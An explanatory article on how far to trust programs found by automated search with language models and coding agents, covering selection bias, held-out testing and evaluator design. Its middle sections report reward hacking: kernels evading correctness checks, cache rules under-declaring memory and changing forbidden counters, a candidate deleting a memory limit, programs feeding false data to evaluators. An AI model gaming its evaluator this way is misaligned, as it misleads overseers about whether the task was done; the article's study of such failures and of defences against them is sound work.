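# How to judge whether a program found by automated search can be trusted

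## Programs found by search, and what it means to trust one

In automated program search, a computer generates a large number of programs, runs each one, measures how well it does on a task, and keeps the best. Engineers and researchers use it to find rules for packing and scheduling, controllers for games and simulated robots, and faster versions of the numerical routines that run on graphics chips. The search gives them a working program and a score, but often no person has written the program's central logic, and sometimes no one has read it. To decide whether to use the program, they need to judge how much evidence the score provides and how much more checking the program needs.

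### The search loop

The search is a loop, often repeated thousands or millions of times. A generator proposes a new program, the candidate. An evaluator, itself a piece of code, runs the candidate and returns its score. A selection step then picks which earlier programs the generator will build on next. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens the process to natural selection, with the generator supplying variation and the evaluator measuring fitness.

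*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's FunSearch. A person supplies an evaluator, a starting program, which may be trivial, and usually a skeleton of fixed code around the one function that the search may change. FunSearch picks two earlier candidates, favouring high scores and short code, and places them in a prompt with the lower-scoring one first. A language model then writes the next version. The evaluator runs that version on the search set, a set of instances (concrete input problems, such as particular lists of items to pack), and combines the results into one score, for example by averaging.

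FunSearch discards any candidate that exceeds its time or memory limit or returns an invalid answer. The rest go into a database divided into several separate populations, or "islands", which keep the search from settling too early on a single idea. Every four hours, the system wipes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island. The published results used about a million samples from the language model.

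The oldest kind of generator makes random changes to a program. A language model, such as the one in FunSearch, writes code that resembles what a programmer might try. A coding agent, which is a language model that can open files, run programs and read the output, can also investigate why a candidate failed. For example, in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write a policy (a program that repeatedly chooses an action from what it observes) for the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. One early version returned the ball reliably but stalled at 387 points because the ball had fallen into a repeating path and hit no new bricks. Codex examined the video and the last few dozen steps, found the problem, and added a rule that shifts the paddle's aim when no points have come for a while. The score rose to 507, and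 later edits took it to 839 and then to 864, the maximum.

Even when the generator is this capable, programs can still be judged by score alone. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to controlling the flow of a fluid. The agent may change only the controller's source code, not the simulator or the reward, and it revises the code based solely on the performance it observes.

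The method has a long history. Genetic programming evolves programs by random mutation and recombination, using a menu of operations that the user must design for each problem. The related field of hyper-heuristics uses such methods to evolve heuristics, rules that give good but not guaranteed answers to hard problems. In 2023, FunSearch replaced the hand-made menu with a language model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, followed in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it evolves files of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch evolved a single short function, that it needs thousands of samples rather than millions, and that it can optimize for several measures of quality at once. Google's data centers were already using a scheduling rule it had found when Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the system. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud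 customers in July 2026. That same year, coding agents began writing whole policies. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, gave Codex the source code of a range of simulated environments. On 15 of 16 tasks, its policies did better than those from a standard form of reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error.

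### Online bin packing and the rule c12

One of FunSearch's programs is short enough to read at a glance, so it serves here as a running example. It addresses bin packing, the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of fixed capacity as possible. The problem comes up in cutting materials and in assigning jobs to computers. It is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case exactly in reasonable time. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next one appears.

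Two simple heuristics are the most widely used in practice. First Fit puts the item into the first bin with enough room. Best Fit puts it into the bin with the least free space that can still hold it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues started from Best Fit and let the search change only a scoring function. This function takes the size of the new item and the free space in every bin, and returns a score for each bin. The rest of the program is fixed and places the item in the bin with the highest score.

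*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) reprints c12, the program found for one family of instances, and gives its origin. FunSearch evolved it on 20 instances of 120 items each, with whole-number sizes drawn at random from 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150. The program is about 25 lines of Python, and for each bin it uses only the space that would remain after the item went in.

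| Space left in the bin after placing the item | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | 4 |
| more than 2, up to 3 | 3 |
| more than 3, up to 5 | 2 |
| more than 5, up to 7 | 1 |
| more than 7, up to 9 | 0.9 |
| more than 9, up to 12 | 0.95 |
| more than 12, up to 15 | 0.97 |
| more than 15, up to 18 | 0.98 |
| more than 18, up to 20 | 0.98 |
| more than 20, up to 21 | 0.98 |
| more than 21 | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and can go into a bin with 64 units free, a bin with 75 units free, or an empty bin with all 150 free. It would leave 4, 15 or 90 units, so the scores are 2, 0.97 and 0.99. The item goes into the first bin, which has the highest score. Best Fit would have made the same choice.

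Without the tight bin, Best Fit puts the item of 60 into the bin with 75 units free. c12 still scores that bin 0.97 and the empty one 0.99, so it opens a new bin rather than leave 15 units free. This is somewhat reasonable because no item is smaller than 20, so those 15 units would have stayed empty. But whether it helps depends on the items that come later. If the item of 60 is the last on the list, c12 uses one more bin than Best Fit.

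### What is missing when nobody wrote the program

Three neighbouring rows of the table have the same score, 0.98. If a colleague had written the code, a reviewer would ask whether the rows once had different values, whether someone meant to tune them later, or whether one of them is a typing error. c12 has no such author to ask, because its rows are there only because a language model wrote them and the program around them scored well. A language model can give a reason for any line, but that reason would be a new guess about the code, not a record of what was intended.

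Coding agents reduce this problem somewhat. Weng had Codex log its trials with summaries and reasons for failure, so a later reader can sometimes find out which failure prompted an edit. This log is closer to an ordinary project history than anything in the table above, but someone has to set it up.

A program found by search may also lack a stated purpose. A request, a design document or the team's memory usually records what a human-written program is for, but a program from a search may have only its evaluator. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that the cloud version of AlphaEvolve needs just two inputs, a seed program and an evaluator. Users can add a plain-language description of the problem to the prompt, which helps the model make better proposals. The description isn't used for scoring,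 however, so selection follows the evaluator where the two disagree.

The evaluator therefore stands in for a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do, and it is hard to get right. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months uncovering constraints that would steer the system toward valid solutions but that they could not state at the outset. Novikov and colleagues concede that some desirable qualities, such as simplicity, are difficult to capture in an evaluator, and they offer the option of having a language model grade candidates on them. In the case of c12, the search rewarded packing 20 lists into few bins. It did not account for lists with items smaller than 20 or for how bad a packing could ever be.

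A person's program isn't trustworthy by default either, since programmers also forget their reasons and write vague specifications. But a reviewer of a program found by search often has no author to ask, and has to learn from the tests and the code what an author might have explained. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains, a software company and AlphaEvolve customer, who describes a division of labour in which the search does the exploring while engineers remain responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

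### Trust as a claim with three parts

We can judge whether a program can be trusted only after specifying a property, a range of inputs and a degree of confidence. "c12 is a good packing rule" specifies none of these. Herrmann and Pallez ran c12 on 1,000 random lists of 500 items, with sizes from 20 to 100 and capacity 150, and it beat Best Fit by 2.0% on average. This supports the much more definite claim that c12 uses fewer bins than Best Fit on average for long lists of that particular kind, with the confidence that a sample of 1,000 lists can give. Someone who packs 30 items at a time, or whose bins hold 100 units, learns very little from this result.

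People tend to leave out the range of conditions in which a program works, which can mislead. Zhang and colleagues tested policies from Codex on MiniGrid, a set of navigation puzzles on a grid in which the policy sees only a small square of cells around its position. With the standard view of seven by seven cells, the policies succeeded every time on all four puzzles. Run unchanged with a view of five by five, they succeeded 0% of the time on three puzzles and 1% on the fourth. Showing them the whole grid, which should help, gave success rates between 0% and about 11%. The policies failed because their code expected observations of a particular shape, and a single round of revision brought success back to at least 98% on every puzzle. The original policies had solved the puzzles with only one size of view, and nobody could have learned this from their perfect scores.

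Confidence also comes in degrees, which we can sometimes calculate. If a program runs on 1,000 independent random instances without failing, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 instances of the same kind. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of instances. A proof is stronger because it covers every input in its range, but only if its assumptions hold for the program as it actually runs.

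### Four properties that a score runs together

The claim needs to specify the property as carefully as the range. At least four properties can matter when someone proposes to use a searched program, and evidence for one may not support the others.

At the most basic level, trusting a program means trusting that it runs safely: it finishes in time, stays within its memory limit, returns valid output and accesses nothing it shouldn't. FunSearch discards candidates that break their limits, which gives some assurance of this for the instances in the search set. Because c12 only compares numbers, a reader can check most of the rest in a minute, but a candidate with hundreds of lines is harder to check.

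The score must also be genuine, meaning that the program got it by doing the task. In evaluator exploitation, a program instead scores well through a flaw or gap in the evaluator. InfoQ (2026), reporting on AlphaEvolve's general release, warns that an evolutionary search will exploit whatever the evaluator doesn't measure, such as by producing fast code that is subtly wrong in ways the tests miss. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a search that keeps whatever scores best will keep such code whenever it turns up.

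A program can score well without exploiting any flaw in the scoring and still perform poorly on new inputs. Its rules may fit accidental features of the search set, and the score of the best of a million candidates is usually partly luck. Performance on new inputs is therefore a separate property, and it is the one that matters day to day for most users.

Finally, the worst case must be tolerable, and good average performance does not guarantee this, as Best Fit shows. *An All-Around Near-Optimal Solution for the Classic Bin Packing Problem* (2014) gives Best Fit an average-case ratio of 1, where the ratio is the number of bins used divided by the fewest possible. On long random lists, the space Best Fit wastes grows only a little faster than the square root of the number of items, while the number of bins grows in proportion to the number of items, so the wasted share becomes negligible.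 But its worst-case ratio is 1.7, so an unlucky or hostile list can make it use close to 70% more bins than necessary. Dósa and Sgall proved in 2014 that the ratio never exceeds 1.7, as *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) recounts.

The two measures can also conflict. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that packing rules with strong worst-case guarantees often do poorly in practice. A user who cares about the monthly total of bins might reasonably choose a different rule from a user who cannot tolerate one terrible day. c12 beats Best Fit on average, but Best Fit's worst-case ceiling of 1.7 does not automatically apply to c12, even though the search started from Best Fit.

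Three checks can provide evidence that a program's search score does not. Held-out evaluation runs the program on instances that were not used in the search or in choosing the final program. Adversarial testing looks for inputs on which the program does badly. Reading the code means working out what the program will do, including on untested inputs.

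## Why a high score is weak evidence after a search

A program's search score can be too high for two unrelated reasons. The program may have been lucky with the instances in the search set, or it may be exploiting a loophole that lets it score well without doing the task. Adding instances reduces the effect of luck but often leaves the loophole open, and the score can still be inflated by luck after the loophole is closed.

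### The best of many scores is too high

Suppose a search produces 1,000 equally good candidates. The evaluator runs each on 20 instances, and a candidate's result on any one instance varies around its true average with a standard deviation of 1%. Averaging over 20 instances reduces the score's typical error (its standard error) to 1%/√20, or about 0.224%.

That is a decent measurement for a single candidate, but the search reports the highest of 1,000 such scores. Since all the candidates are equally good, the winner's lead is entirely due to luck. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score is on average 3.24 standard errors above the truth, which makes the winner look about 0.72% better than it is.

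| Candidates | Winner's average lead, in standard errors | Apparent gain with 20 instances | Apparent gain with 2,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.34% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.56% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.72% | 0.07% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.09% | 0.11% |

Going from 1,000 candidates to a million increases the error by only 50%, while using a hundred times as many instances cuts it to a tenth. Whether this error matters depends on the size of the claimed gain. Under these assumptions, a packing rule that beats the old one by 0.5% on its search set may be no better, but luck could not plausibly produce a lead of 30%.

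The calculation overstates the problem in one respect, because the errors in a real search are rarely independent. FunSearch scored c12 and its rivals on the same 20 lists. If those lists happened to contain items that fit together neatly, every candidate would have used fewer bins. This shared luck would not have helped any one of them win, since only luck specific to one candidate does that. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of ρ, the winner's average excess over its rivals is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, the 0.72% becomes 0.23%. Shared luck still affects the absolute score, so it is worth reporting a candidate's lead over a familiar rule on the same lists as well as its number of bins.

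Real candidates also differ in quality, so quality usually explains part of the winner's lead. Suppose true quality and the errors are both normally distributed across candidates, with standard deviations q and e. Luck then accounts, on average, for e²/(q² + e²) of the winner's lead over the average candidate. If e is 0.224%, that share is a sixth when q is 0.5% and five sixths when q is 0.1%.

A high score can become weaker evidence as a search goes on. Early candidates differ a great deal, so the highest scorers are mostly better programs. Once the large improvements run out, the search is comparing small variations on one good program, and much of the remaining progress may be luck. The lucky variants then become the parents of the next candidates. Over many rounds, the program can overfit by relying on features of its 20 lists that do not recur elsewhere. Held-out evaluation is the usual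 remedy.

Some evaluators also add noise, because they give the same program a different score each time. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied three open-source search systems to ten problems in computer systems. One problem was a network simulation in which data flows start at slightly random times. On this problem, one of the search systems, GEPA, rejected 89–97% of the proposed programs. Noise in its quick preliminary comparisons can make it reject good ones. Another, ShinkaEvolve, summarizes early successes to guide the later search, and it can treat noise as a pattern. Identical runs of ShinkaEvolve differed by almost 15 points on a problem where the best human design scores about 69.

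Cheng and colleagues recommend running each candidate several times and taking the median score. This reduces the effect of noise in the measurement, but not of luck in the choice of instances. Running c12 a hundred times on its 20 lists would add no information, because it always packs a given list the same way.

### Wrong programs that pass

In the example above, luck makes a program look about one percent better. Exploiting the evaluator has no such limit, because a program that skips most of the work can look many times better than one that does it.

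Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, meaning that they really do the task, and let f be the share of wrong candidates that pass the evaluator anyway. If every correct candidate passes, then

P(correct | passes) = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If p, the share of candidates that are correct, and f, the share of wrong candidates that pass, are both 1%, then 10,000 candidates include 100 correct programs and 9,900 wrong ones. If all 100 correct programs pass, along with 99 of the wrong ones, about half of the 199 passing programs are wrong, even though the evaluator rejects 99% of wrong programs.

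The same evaluator would work very well on code from a careful colleague. If 90% of the colleague's programs were correct, 99.9% of those that passed would be correct too. In a search on a hard problem, where perhaps one program in 10,000 is correct, 99% of those that passed would be wrong. A test suite that has worked well for a team for years may therefore be much too weak for a search, where most programs are wrong.

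The value of f depends on which wrong programs the search produces, not just on the evaluator. Most early failures are ordinary ones like crashes and invalid answers, which the evaluator catches. Eventually a candidate may exploit something the evaluator doesn't check. If this brings a high score, the selection step makes that candidate a parent, and its descendants tend to exploit the same gap. A growing share of the wrong candidates then pass, so f rises as the search goes on. Correct candidates may also become rarer, because the search is no longer building on them.

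Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found high-scoring programs that exploited the evaluator in the logs of 600 search runs across five tasks and three search methods. In one task, the program had to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The highest-scoring program scheduled only 3 of them, and the evaluator accepted the result as an extremely fast schedule. In the worst affected run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced.

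The winner of a search is also more likely to be wrong than the formula implies, because the formula applies to a passing program picked at random. A search returns the program with the highest score, and an exploit often scores higher than any valid program can. Oved and colleagues found that only 3 of 120 runs on the scheduling task ended with a program that failed to place every transaction. Those 3 runs were enough to decide the comparison because the researchers kept the best program across many runs. One search method appeared to do 5.06 times as well as asking the model for many independent programs at the same cost. After they reran the programs and counted the transactions, the ratio was 1.02.

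### The cache-eviction experiment

A cache keeps copies of data in fast memory, and when it is full, an eviction rule determines what to discard. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 write eviction rules for a cache simulator. They scored the rules on ten recordings of real storage traffic, relative to a simple rule that discards whatever entered the cache first.

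The researchers began with an evolutionary loop of fifty rounds. A rule may store information about each object in the cache, such as how often programs have used it. This information takes up memory, and the simulator relied on each rule to declare how much. When the researchers read the code, they found that all fifty rules declared too little. Several, including the best, declared 16 bytes per object and used up to 40. The simulator therefore let in more objects than the cache had room for, so requested data was in the cache more often than it should have been.

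After the researchers corrected the declarations by hand, the best of the fifty still beat the simple rule by 1.2% to 13.66%, performing about as well as several rules designed by people. The exploit had exaggerated a real improvement. It may well have begun as a misunderstanding of what the number was for, but the evaluator still gave it a higher score.

The researchers then gave the job to a coding agent, which could read and edit the whole simulator, and ran it ten times. None of the ten rules under-declared its memory, but four altered internal counters that rules may read but must not change. One rule also had a double free, a bug in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice, which can crash the program or corrupt its data. The simulator can remove an object either because the eviction rule picked it or because someone asked to delete that particular object. No test triggered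 the bug because it was in the code for handling deletion requests, and the evaluator never made any.

Ten runs with one model and one simulator are too few to say how often such faults occur. The search favoured rules that declared too little memory because doing so raised their scores. The double free brought no advantage and survived only because nothing tested for it. A reviewer who investigates suspiciously high scores might well find the false memory declarations, but could not tell from the score that the double free was there.

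### GPU kernels and the repair of their benchmark

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used evolutionary search to write kernels, the small routines that run on graphics chips. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported Sakana's claim that some of these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the versions in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. Outside testers could not confirm the speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then acknowledged the search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

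Sakana's researchers then examined the benchmark itself. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of their search on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark for writing fast kernels, and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks they considered flawed. Some kernels on the flawed tasks had false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

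Two examples show that a speedup can be meaningless even when the output is correct. One kernel was 51 times faster than the reference at multiplying a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal. The reference was wasteful, so any sensible program would have beaten it easily. The other kernel was 124 times faster on a long calculation whose last step always gives 1, whatever the input, because it skipped the calculation and wrote in the 1.

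Lange and colleagues excluded more than 80 of the 200 tasks, most because the reference was inefficient. They dropped whole tasks rather than only the suspicious kernels, so the lower average also leaves out any genuine speedups on those tasks. Their replacement benchmark runs each kernel with several input sizes and starting states, and measures its speed in more than one way.

The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how the maintainers of KernelBench also repaired their benchmark. The evaluation organization METR had filtered out 43 tasks, some because the output barely changed with the input. The maintainers fixed most of the flawed tasks and replaced a few. They also found dozens of tasks that ran for only millionths of a second, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel hid the difference between good and bad code. They resized the tasks to take between 1 and 15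 milliseconds.

The most useful additional check is probably to compare a program's running time with the minimum the hardware allows. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision in question, so the job needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel that appears to finish sooner cannot have done the full multiplication in that time.

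But this check can miss most programs that skip work. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, applied it to kernels that agents had written for 59 KernelBench problems. It rarely flagged any, because most kernels that skipped work were still slower than the physical limit. The researchers relied mainly on a language model that read the code, along with a filter for programs that only called existing library routines. In the worst case, removing the offending kernels reduced the average speedup from 5.34 times to 2.85. They also saw the inheritance described above, with agents reusing shortcuts they had found in earlier attempts.

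Instructing the model not to cheat did not reliably reduce exploits. When Hari and colleagues added such instructions for the smallest of their three models, the number of exploits fell from 35 to 19 in one setup but rose from 50 to 95 in another. The instructions did greatly reduce the number of programs that only called library routines, from 345 to 51 in one setup. Those programs are a borderline case because they compute the right answer, sometimes very fast. The researchers excluded them because they wanted to measure how well agents write new kernels, but someone who only wants the job done faster might keep them.

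The same team went back through Sakana's original archive of about 30,000 kernels to find the fastest acceptable one for each of its 59 problems. They found one for 52 problems, with an average speedup of 1.13 times, based on Sakana's own timings and without rerunning the kernels. Sakana's figure of 10 to 100 times described its best results, so it is not directly comparable to this average, but 1.13 times is much closer to what a user of the archive could have expected.

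### Rules that nobody thought to state

The kernel exploits got around existing checks, but in other cases the evaluator lacks a rule that seemed too obvious to write down. Cheng and colleagues studied, among other problems, load balancing for language models built from many sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process any piece of text. Popular experts need copies on several chips, and a load balancer decides how many copies each expert gets and where they go. The evaluator rewarded balancers that ran fast and spread the work evenly. One candidate achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight.

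Any engineer would have known that a model needs all its experts, but the evaluator didn't check for this. The researchers fixed it by adding one line that requires at least one copy of every expert. The hard part was foreseeing that the line would be needed. Searches can help with this, because engineers can see from a candidate this absurd what they left out. A candidate that dropped only 2% of the experts would have been much easier to miss.

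False successes also occur in mathematics, even though its rules are exact. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a "cheating phenomenon" that mathematicians encountered when they applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. Some problems ask for a function that is never negative. A computer cannot test infinitely many points one by one, so an evaluator may check only a finite set of them. A search can then find a function that is positive at every tested point but negative somewhere in between. Other false successes came from code that relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

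Testing at more points narrows the gaps between them but doesn't remove them. Sometimes a bound on the function's slope can rule out failures in the gaps. If the slope is never steeper than L and neighbouring test points are a distance h apart, then every point between them is within h/2 of a tested one, and the function can fall by at most Lh/2 over that distance. An evaluator that requires a value of at least Lh/2 at every test point therefore guarantees that the function is never negative between them, but it will also reject some valid functions that come close to zero.

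### Defences for the evaluator

Developers who run these searches have built up precautions, and several of those below come from Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users. "Reward hacking" is another common name for evaluator exploitation.

| Defence | Failure it stops |
|---|---|
| Keep the scoring code in a file the model cannot see | Programs written to suit the details of the scoring |
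| Allow edits only inside a marked block, and check that the rest is unchanged | Programs that delete a limit or rewrite a test |
| Ban functions that inspect or run other code | Programs that reach into the evaluator or its data |
| Run the program twice on the same input and compare the outputs | Programs that gamble on randomness |
| Flag runs that finish implausibly fast | Stored answers and skipped work |
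| Recompute every reported quantity from the output | Programs that misreport their own cost or leave work out |

Hiding the scoring code is easy, but it prevents less than it seems to, because a search can find a gap in the scoring by chance without seeing the code. In the cache experiment, the model in the simple loop had only a description of the simulator, yet that loop produced the false memory declarations. The agents that could read everything did not make that mistake, though they made others.

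The evidence for restricting edits is better. Cheng and colleagues found that exploits became more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite a whole file. In a task about placing models on chips, one candidate deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error, and carried on without a limit. In another task, on sending data between clouds, a candidate cut 90% of the cost by not sending all the data. Both had changed code that was not part of the problem. The researchers suggest starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

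The rules in the cache experiment altered the counters while running, so comparing the program's text before and after would not have caught the change. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to give each rule a copy of the counters, or the developers could have the model write in a language that cannot change them.

Repeat runs can also miss an exploit, because they expose only behaviour that varies. In the data-transfer task, Oved and colleagues found programs that gave the evaluator false information about the network, which made it calculate too low a price. Rerunning them produced the same low price every time. The researchers caught the exploit by comparing the submitted information with the real network.

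This suggests that the evaluator should never rely on a value the candidate reports if it can compute that value itself. It can count the transactions, measure the memory and look up the prices. Oved and colleagues have some evidence that this works. Two of their five tasks were geometry problems whose evaluators check the submitted points directly, and an audit of 120 runs on each found no exploits. Geometry is an easy case, though, since a short program can check the whole answer.

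Common recommendations conflict on whether to fix test inputs or vary them. Google Cloud advises fixing the random seeds, the numbers from which a computer generates random test inputs, so that every candidate is tested on the same inputs. This makes comparisons fairer because no candidate gets easier inputs than another, but it also lets the search overfit to those inputs. The KernelBench maintainers added more varied random inputs to expose errors that a single kind of input would hide. A sensible compromise is to use the same inputs while comparing candidates, then test the winner on new ones before trusting it.

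The other conflict is over whether an evaluator should reject candidates that break a rule or subtract a penalty from their score. Cheng and colleagues prefer penalties, because a program that fails may contain a good idea that a later one can use. But if breaking the rule raises the score by more than the penalty lowers it, the search will favor programs that break it, as Google Cloud also warns. To get the benefits of both approaches, a search can let rule-breaking programs serve as parents with a reduced score but never accept one as the final program.

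c12 comes out of all this rather well. Fixed code did the placing and the counting, so c12 had no way to leave out an item or misreport a total, and its search score is very likely genuine. The doubt that remains about it is the statistical one, because FunSearch picked it from a very large number of candidates on the strength of just 20 lists.

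## Held-out evaluation: performance on inputs the search never saw

If c12 won its search only because 20 particular lists suited it, its lead should shrink or vanish on other lists. Held-out evaluation checks whether it does. People often learn less from it than they expect, because they look at the results too often or take the new instances from the same narrow source as the old ones.

### Three sets of instances

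A careful search needs two sets of instances besides the search set, a selection set and a held-out set. When the search ends, engineers run its best few candidates on the selection set and choose the winner by those scores. This removes most of the advantage that candidates gained by luck on the search set. But the winner may still be the luckiest of those candidates on the selection set, so its score there is slightly too high as well. Engineers therefore report the winner's score on the held-out set, which they use only once, after every choice is final.

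In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) followed most of this procedure. They evolved short programs that use a language model's internal signals to estimate whether a factual claim is wrong. The search scored candidates on the training part of PopQA, a collection of factual questions. They shortlisted 30 programs on PopQA's validation part, then tested them on its test part and on eight other datasets. The best programs beat the strongest hand-made method on six of the nine datasets and tied on another. However, ranking the 30 finalists on the test data favours programs that did well there partly by luck, so the middle-ranked program is a fairer guide to what the search produces than the top one.

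The split also has to keep related instances together. In the cache experiment, for example, if engineers put the first half of each traffic recording in the search set and the second half in the held-out set, many of the same popular files would appear in both, and a rule fitted to those files would do well on both. Each recording therefore has to go entirely into one set. When the program will run on future traffic, the most recent recordings make the best held-out set.

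### How many instances are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error that holds however the scores are distributed. Suppose each of n independent instances gives a score between 0 and 1. The chance that their average misses the program's true average by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this chance to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With 1,000 instances and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 0.043, or 4.3 points on a scale of 100.

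If engineers compare m programs on the same instances, the chance that at least one average is off by more than ε is up to m times as large. The 2 in the formula becomes 2m, and for 1,000 programs the margin grows to 7.3 points. This wider margin covers all the programs at once, including whichever ranks first.

| Programs compared | Margin with 20 instances | Margin with 1,000 instances | Margin with 10,000 instances |
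|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4 points | 4.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 51.5 points | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 66.2 points | 9.4 points | 3.0 points |

The margins are wide because the inequality holds even for scores that jump between 0 and 1, while packing results vary much less. If engineers can guarantee that c12 and Best Fit never differ by more than 10% on any list, the difference covers a range of 0.2 instead of 1, and the 4.3-point margin shrinks to 0.86 points. A standard error calculated from the results is usually smaller still, but it is only an estimate and can be badly wrong when a few rare instances have extreme scores.

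When each trial either passes or fails, a record with no failures gives a much tighter bound. If a program fails on a share p of instances, it passes n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So after n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the bound is about 0.1%. One failure among the 3,000 raises it to about 0.16%.

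The rule assumes that the trials were not used to choose the program. If 1,000 candidates took the same 3,000 tests and engineers kept one that passed them all, the bound becomes ln(1,000/0.05)/3,000, or 0.33%. Showing by testing alone that a program fails less than once in a million instances takes about three million clean trials.

### Why a held-out set wears out

The margin for many programs applies only if the engineers chose those programs before seeing any results. Suppose instead that they try 100 small changes to a program, one after another, and check each on the same held-out set. None of the changes makes a real difference, but each moves the score up or down by 0.1 points by chance. If the engineers keep every change that seems to help, they will keep about 50 and see a false gain of about 5 points. If they had tested the 100 changes separately and kept only the best one, the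 false gain would have been 0.1 points.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to account for such feedback by counting the information that leaks out of the set. There are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of k yes-or-no answers, so the engineers can end up with at most 2ᵏ different programs, and the margin has to cover them all. With 1,000 instances, the margin is 6.4 points for 100 programs fixed in advance, but 19 points for a program shaped by 100 yes-or-no answers. A full numerical score can leak far more than the one bit in a yes-or-no answer.

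A reusable holdout limits how much engineers learn about the held-out set from repeated tests. They submit each program to an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares the program's results on the training data with those on the held-out data. If the two are close, Thresholdout returns only a confirmation. If they differ, it returns a value with random noise added. Engineers can check a very large number of programs this way, as long as they don't overfit too often, because most answers reveal almost nothing about the held-out set.

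A simpler version, which suits program search well, reports only whether each candidate beats the best so far. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had coding agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets. In some runs the agents saw a validation score for every model they submitted, and in others they got only this one bit of feedback. On all eight datasets, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well as the others or slightly better on held-out data.

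The restriction also makes the margin easy to calculate. If a search allows 50 submissions and has just produced its seventh improvement, the first submission must have been one improvement, and the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49, which gives about 14 million possible arrangements. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence for all seven improvements together, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh, a modest increase given that the same set can be used 50 times.

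### How large the gap is in practice

These margins give the worst-case effect of luck, and actual searches often lose much less. In the runs with full scores, Bertran and colleagues found that validation and held-out results stayed close on all eight datasets. They could produce overfitting only by giving agents direct access to the validation data and telling them to maximize the validation result by any means. For some tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. Under these conditions, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of the 102 points they checked.

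They also found a way to detect this overfitting without more data. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the method in at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and had it rebuild the model. A description that short can convey a good method but not a fit to particular validation examples. The rebuilt models fell short of the originals in all 38 overfitted cases and in only 6 of the other 64.

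*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of agents that operate computers, got a very different result with a much smaller search set. A coding agent looked for a way to choose 32 of the 107 tasks so that a model's results on those 32 would predict its score on all 107. It had results from six models, and the evaluator tested each candidate method by predicting each model's score using the other five. Over 34 candidates, the average error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One extra model is too few to measure precisely how good the final method is, but it is enough to show that the near-perfect score can't be trusted. The 642 task results used in the search came from only six models, so the agent had only six examples from which to learn how to predict a new one.

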